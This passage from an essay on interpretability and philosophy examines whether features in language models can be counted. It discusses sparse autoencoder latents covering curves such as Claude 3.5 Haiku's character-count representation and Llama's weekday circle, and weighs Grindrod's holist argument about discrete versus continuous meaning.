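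They don't know whether this happens in real networks, and one of their experiments suggests that it may not. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped dividing the shape into ever smaller pieces. This is probably because the encoder needs a low threshold for a latent to fire on any points at distance 0.5. At distance 2, that threshold lets the latent fire on points at least 75 degrees away on either side, so it can't fire only on a short arc. Engels and colleagues found that the weekday representations in GPT-2 do vary in distance from the centre, forming something more like a cone than a circle.

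### One curve, six dimensions or ten latents

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict where each line will end. To do this, it keeps track of the number of characters since the last line break. There are several ways to count what it uses:

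| What we count | Number |
|---|---|
| Curves | 1 |
| Dimensions needed for 95% of the variance between average vectors | 6 |
| Latents that track the character count | 10 |
| Character counts studied | 150 |

Each latent fires over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and neighbouring ranges overlap. Two or three latents are active at a time, and their relative strengths indicate the position along the curve. In this way, ten latents closely reproduce the average vectors for all 150 character counts.

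Gurnee and colleagues describe the latents and the curve as two views of the same object. We can accept both that there is one curve and that ten latents cover it, because the two totals count different things, as with packs and cards. The case may look like conceptual relativity because we can translate between the two descriptions, apart from some reconstruction error.

There is also a reason to treat the curve as the more basic unit. The model compares the character count with the line width, which lies on a similar curve. One of its attention heads rotates one curve relative to the other, so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head then responds when the line is nearly full. A single rotation does this for every line width, whereas a description in terms of latents has to list many separate interactions, an extra burden that Gurnee and colleagues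 call a "complexity tax". The curve's simplicity is more than a convenience for us, because the rotation is in the model's weights.

Gurnee and colleagues' results also count against the idea that larger dictionaries always divide a curve more finely, because dictionaries of different sizes had latents with very similar ranges. They suggest that the start of the line, where the count is zero, gives the latents a natural anchor. If so, the result might differ for a circle, which has no starting point. Gurnee and colleagues did find some feature splitting, with three latents covering roughly 20 to 45 characters but responding differently to the width of the line.

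### Whether grouping latents gives a stable count

If several latents cover one curve, we could try counting groups of latents instead. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* compares single latents to the blind men in the proverb, who each touch a different part of an elephant and reach different conclusions about it. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one latent fires on cold weather and another on extreme heat. The model arranges temperatures along a curve, which we can see from the group of latents but not from either of these alone.

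*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, the paper behind Goodfire's account, distinguishes three ways in which latents can represent a shape:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents works like a set of coordinates for the whole shape.
- **Shattering:** different latents cover different parts and rarely fire together.
- **Dilution:** many latents cover overlapping parts, and no small group is enough.

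The researchers trained autoencoders on artificial data that combined 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Capture worked best with about four active latents per input and got worse with more or fewer. They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. The autoencoders needed far more latents to reconstruct a shape well than the shape had dimensions. On the curve for years, some latents fired on years with a particular final digit, while others carried information about the decade.

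To find such groups without knowing the shapes in advance, the researchers estimated how strongly each latent's firing raises or lowers the chance that another fires, after allowing for how often each fires and for the influence of the rest. A strong effect either way is a reason to group two latents, since latents for different parts of a curve may exclude each other. Similar directions are a poor guide, because latents that work as coordinates may be at right angles. The method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one that nobody was looking for, about uncertainty in scientific measurements.

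Grouping solves part of the counting problem. Whether a dictionary covers the weekday circle with seven latents or 24, those latents should form one group. There are many equally good ways to cover the same curve, which may also help explain why the unstable latents from different training runs span much the same region without matching one by one. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise one dictionary's unstable latents from their directions alone, and it worked almost as well on a dictionary from another run.

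But even if a region is reproducible, the number of groups in it may not be. The Goodfire researchers ran their search on one dictionary, so we don't know whether a larger one would give the same groups. Someone also has to decide how strongly two latents must be connected to belong to the same group. The latents for final digits and those for decades might form two groups under a strict cutoff, but a single group for years under a looser one. Some latents also respond to more than one thing, which makes the boundaries between groups less clear. The researchers call grouping "a workaround, not a solution", and hope for methods that look for whole shapes from the start.

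### Is there always another feature in between?

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2026) considers a more general threat to counting in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. Grindrod defends a form of holism, on which a word has its meaning because of its relations to other words. We can picture these meanings as a network of points, with stronger connections between words that are closer in meaning. Grindrod wants to add features to this network as further points, but sees a difficulty:

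1. A feature is a direction in activation space.
2. Between any two directions there is a third.
3. So between any two features there is a third, and there are infinitely many features.
4. It is hard to see how a network of separate points could include them all.

The lack of nearest neighbours is a greater problem than infinity alone. Mathematicians can arrange all fractions in a numbered list, but no fraction has a nearest neighbour, because there is another fraction between any two. Grindrod's holism relies on nearest neighbours, because on this view a word has the same meaning in two models to the extent that it has the same neighbours in both.

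Grindrod answers that meaning is at least partly discrete, even though the space is continuous. One dictionary has a latent for salt and a latent for air conditioning, but we shouldn't expect the direction halfway between them to mean anything. Claude 3 Sonnet's latents for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall are close together, but presumably no meaningful feature lies between them either.

This is a good reply to step 3. Not every direction is a feature, so a continuous space doesn't guarantee a continuous range of features. But examples like salt and air conditioning can't show that meaning is discrete everywhere. A single continuous range of features would bring the problem back, and Grindrod concedes in a note that some meanings, such as that of "tall", look continuous.

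The weekday circle seems to be a counterexample, because there are times between noon on Monday and noon on Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found that the phrase "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral 7B's representation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, whether points between two weekdays on the circle represent the times between them.

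They found similar shifts, but clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. They then used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the representation of the day halfway towards its neighbour. This changed the model's predicted time by less than two minutes. A shift of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

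The places between days don't seem to represent uncertainty either. With prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the representation moved towards the centre of the circle along the line for one of the days, not around the circle towards the other. In ordinary web text, the surrounding words shifted all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted this common shift, the days formed seven separate clusters.

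So Grindrod's answer holds up well for weekdays. If the network uses only seven places on the circle, a dictionary with one latent for each has no halfway points to reconstruct, and the error of 0.19 never arises. The answer may not hold for other curves. There are only seven weekdays, so they are especially likely to be represented discretely, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

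Colour and temperature are harder cases for Grindrod, because reddish orange lies between red and orange, and warm lies between cool and hot. The Goodfire researchers found that moving along these curves in Llama 3.1 8B gradually changed the model's colour names and temperature descriptions. That is some evidence of meaningful points in between, but they also saw gradual changes between Wednesday and Thursday, although no day lies between them. Gupta and colleagues found that steering around the weekday circle has smooth effects near the output but sudden ones when it starts in an early layer. Colour and temperature need the same test before we can be confident that the network treats them as continuous.

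If they pass, Grindrod could treat each whole curve as a single point in the network of meanings. That would avoid the infinity, but it would lose some of the relations the holist cares about. "Ice" is closer in meaning to one end of the temperature scale than to the other, so no single distance between "ice" and "temperature" would be right.

### Relative, vague and misplaced counts

These cases show that a count can be indefinite for different reasons. Sometimes it is relative to a scheme. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has one curve for the character count, and ten latents in a particular dictionary cover it. One and ten are both correct answers, depending on whether we are counting curves or that dictionary's latents.

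A count can be vague even when we agree on what to count. If we are counting clusters of activation vectors, two clusters may partly overlap, just as a ridge with two low summits could be one hill or two. A cutoff gives us a number, but a slightly different cutoff would be just as reasonable. The vagueness may be limited to a few clusters. The seven weekday clusters are fairly clear, even if others in the same network are not.

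When we ask how many features a network has, we sometimes wrongly assume that there are separate items to count. Suppose that a network represents hue along a continuous curve, and we ask how many colour features it has between red and yellow. We could cover that part of the curve with five latents or 50, but neither would be the number of colours there. "Infinitely many" isn't much better, because we would still be treating the curve as a collection of features. In Frege's terms, "colour feature" would then be like "red", which doesn't divide what it applies to into countable units the way "card" does.

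In this last case, the dictionary of 50 is more accurate than the dictionary of five, and one of 500 would be more accurate still. This isn't conceptual relativity, because five and 50 aren't each correct in their own scheme. If there are no separate items to count, other questions still have answers, such as how many dimensions the curve occupies or how finely the network distinguishes positions along it. Gurnee and colleagues measured something like this for the character count. They trained classifiers to read the count from an early layer, and these were typically off by about five characters, so the network's early estimate is much less precise than the 150 separate values suggest.

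A single network may contain all of these cases. To count all its features, we would have to add the weekdays, which may be seven separate items, to colour, which may not consist of separate items.
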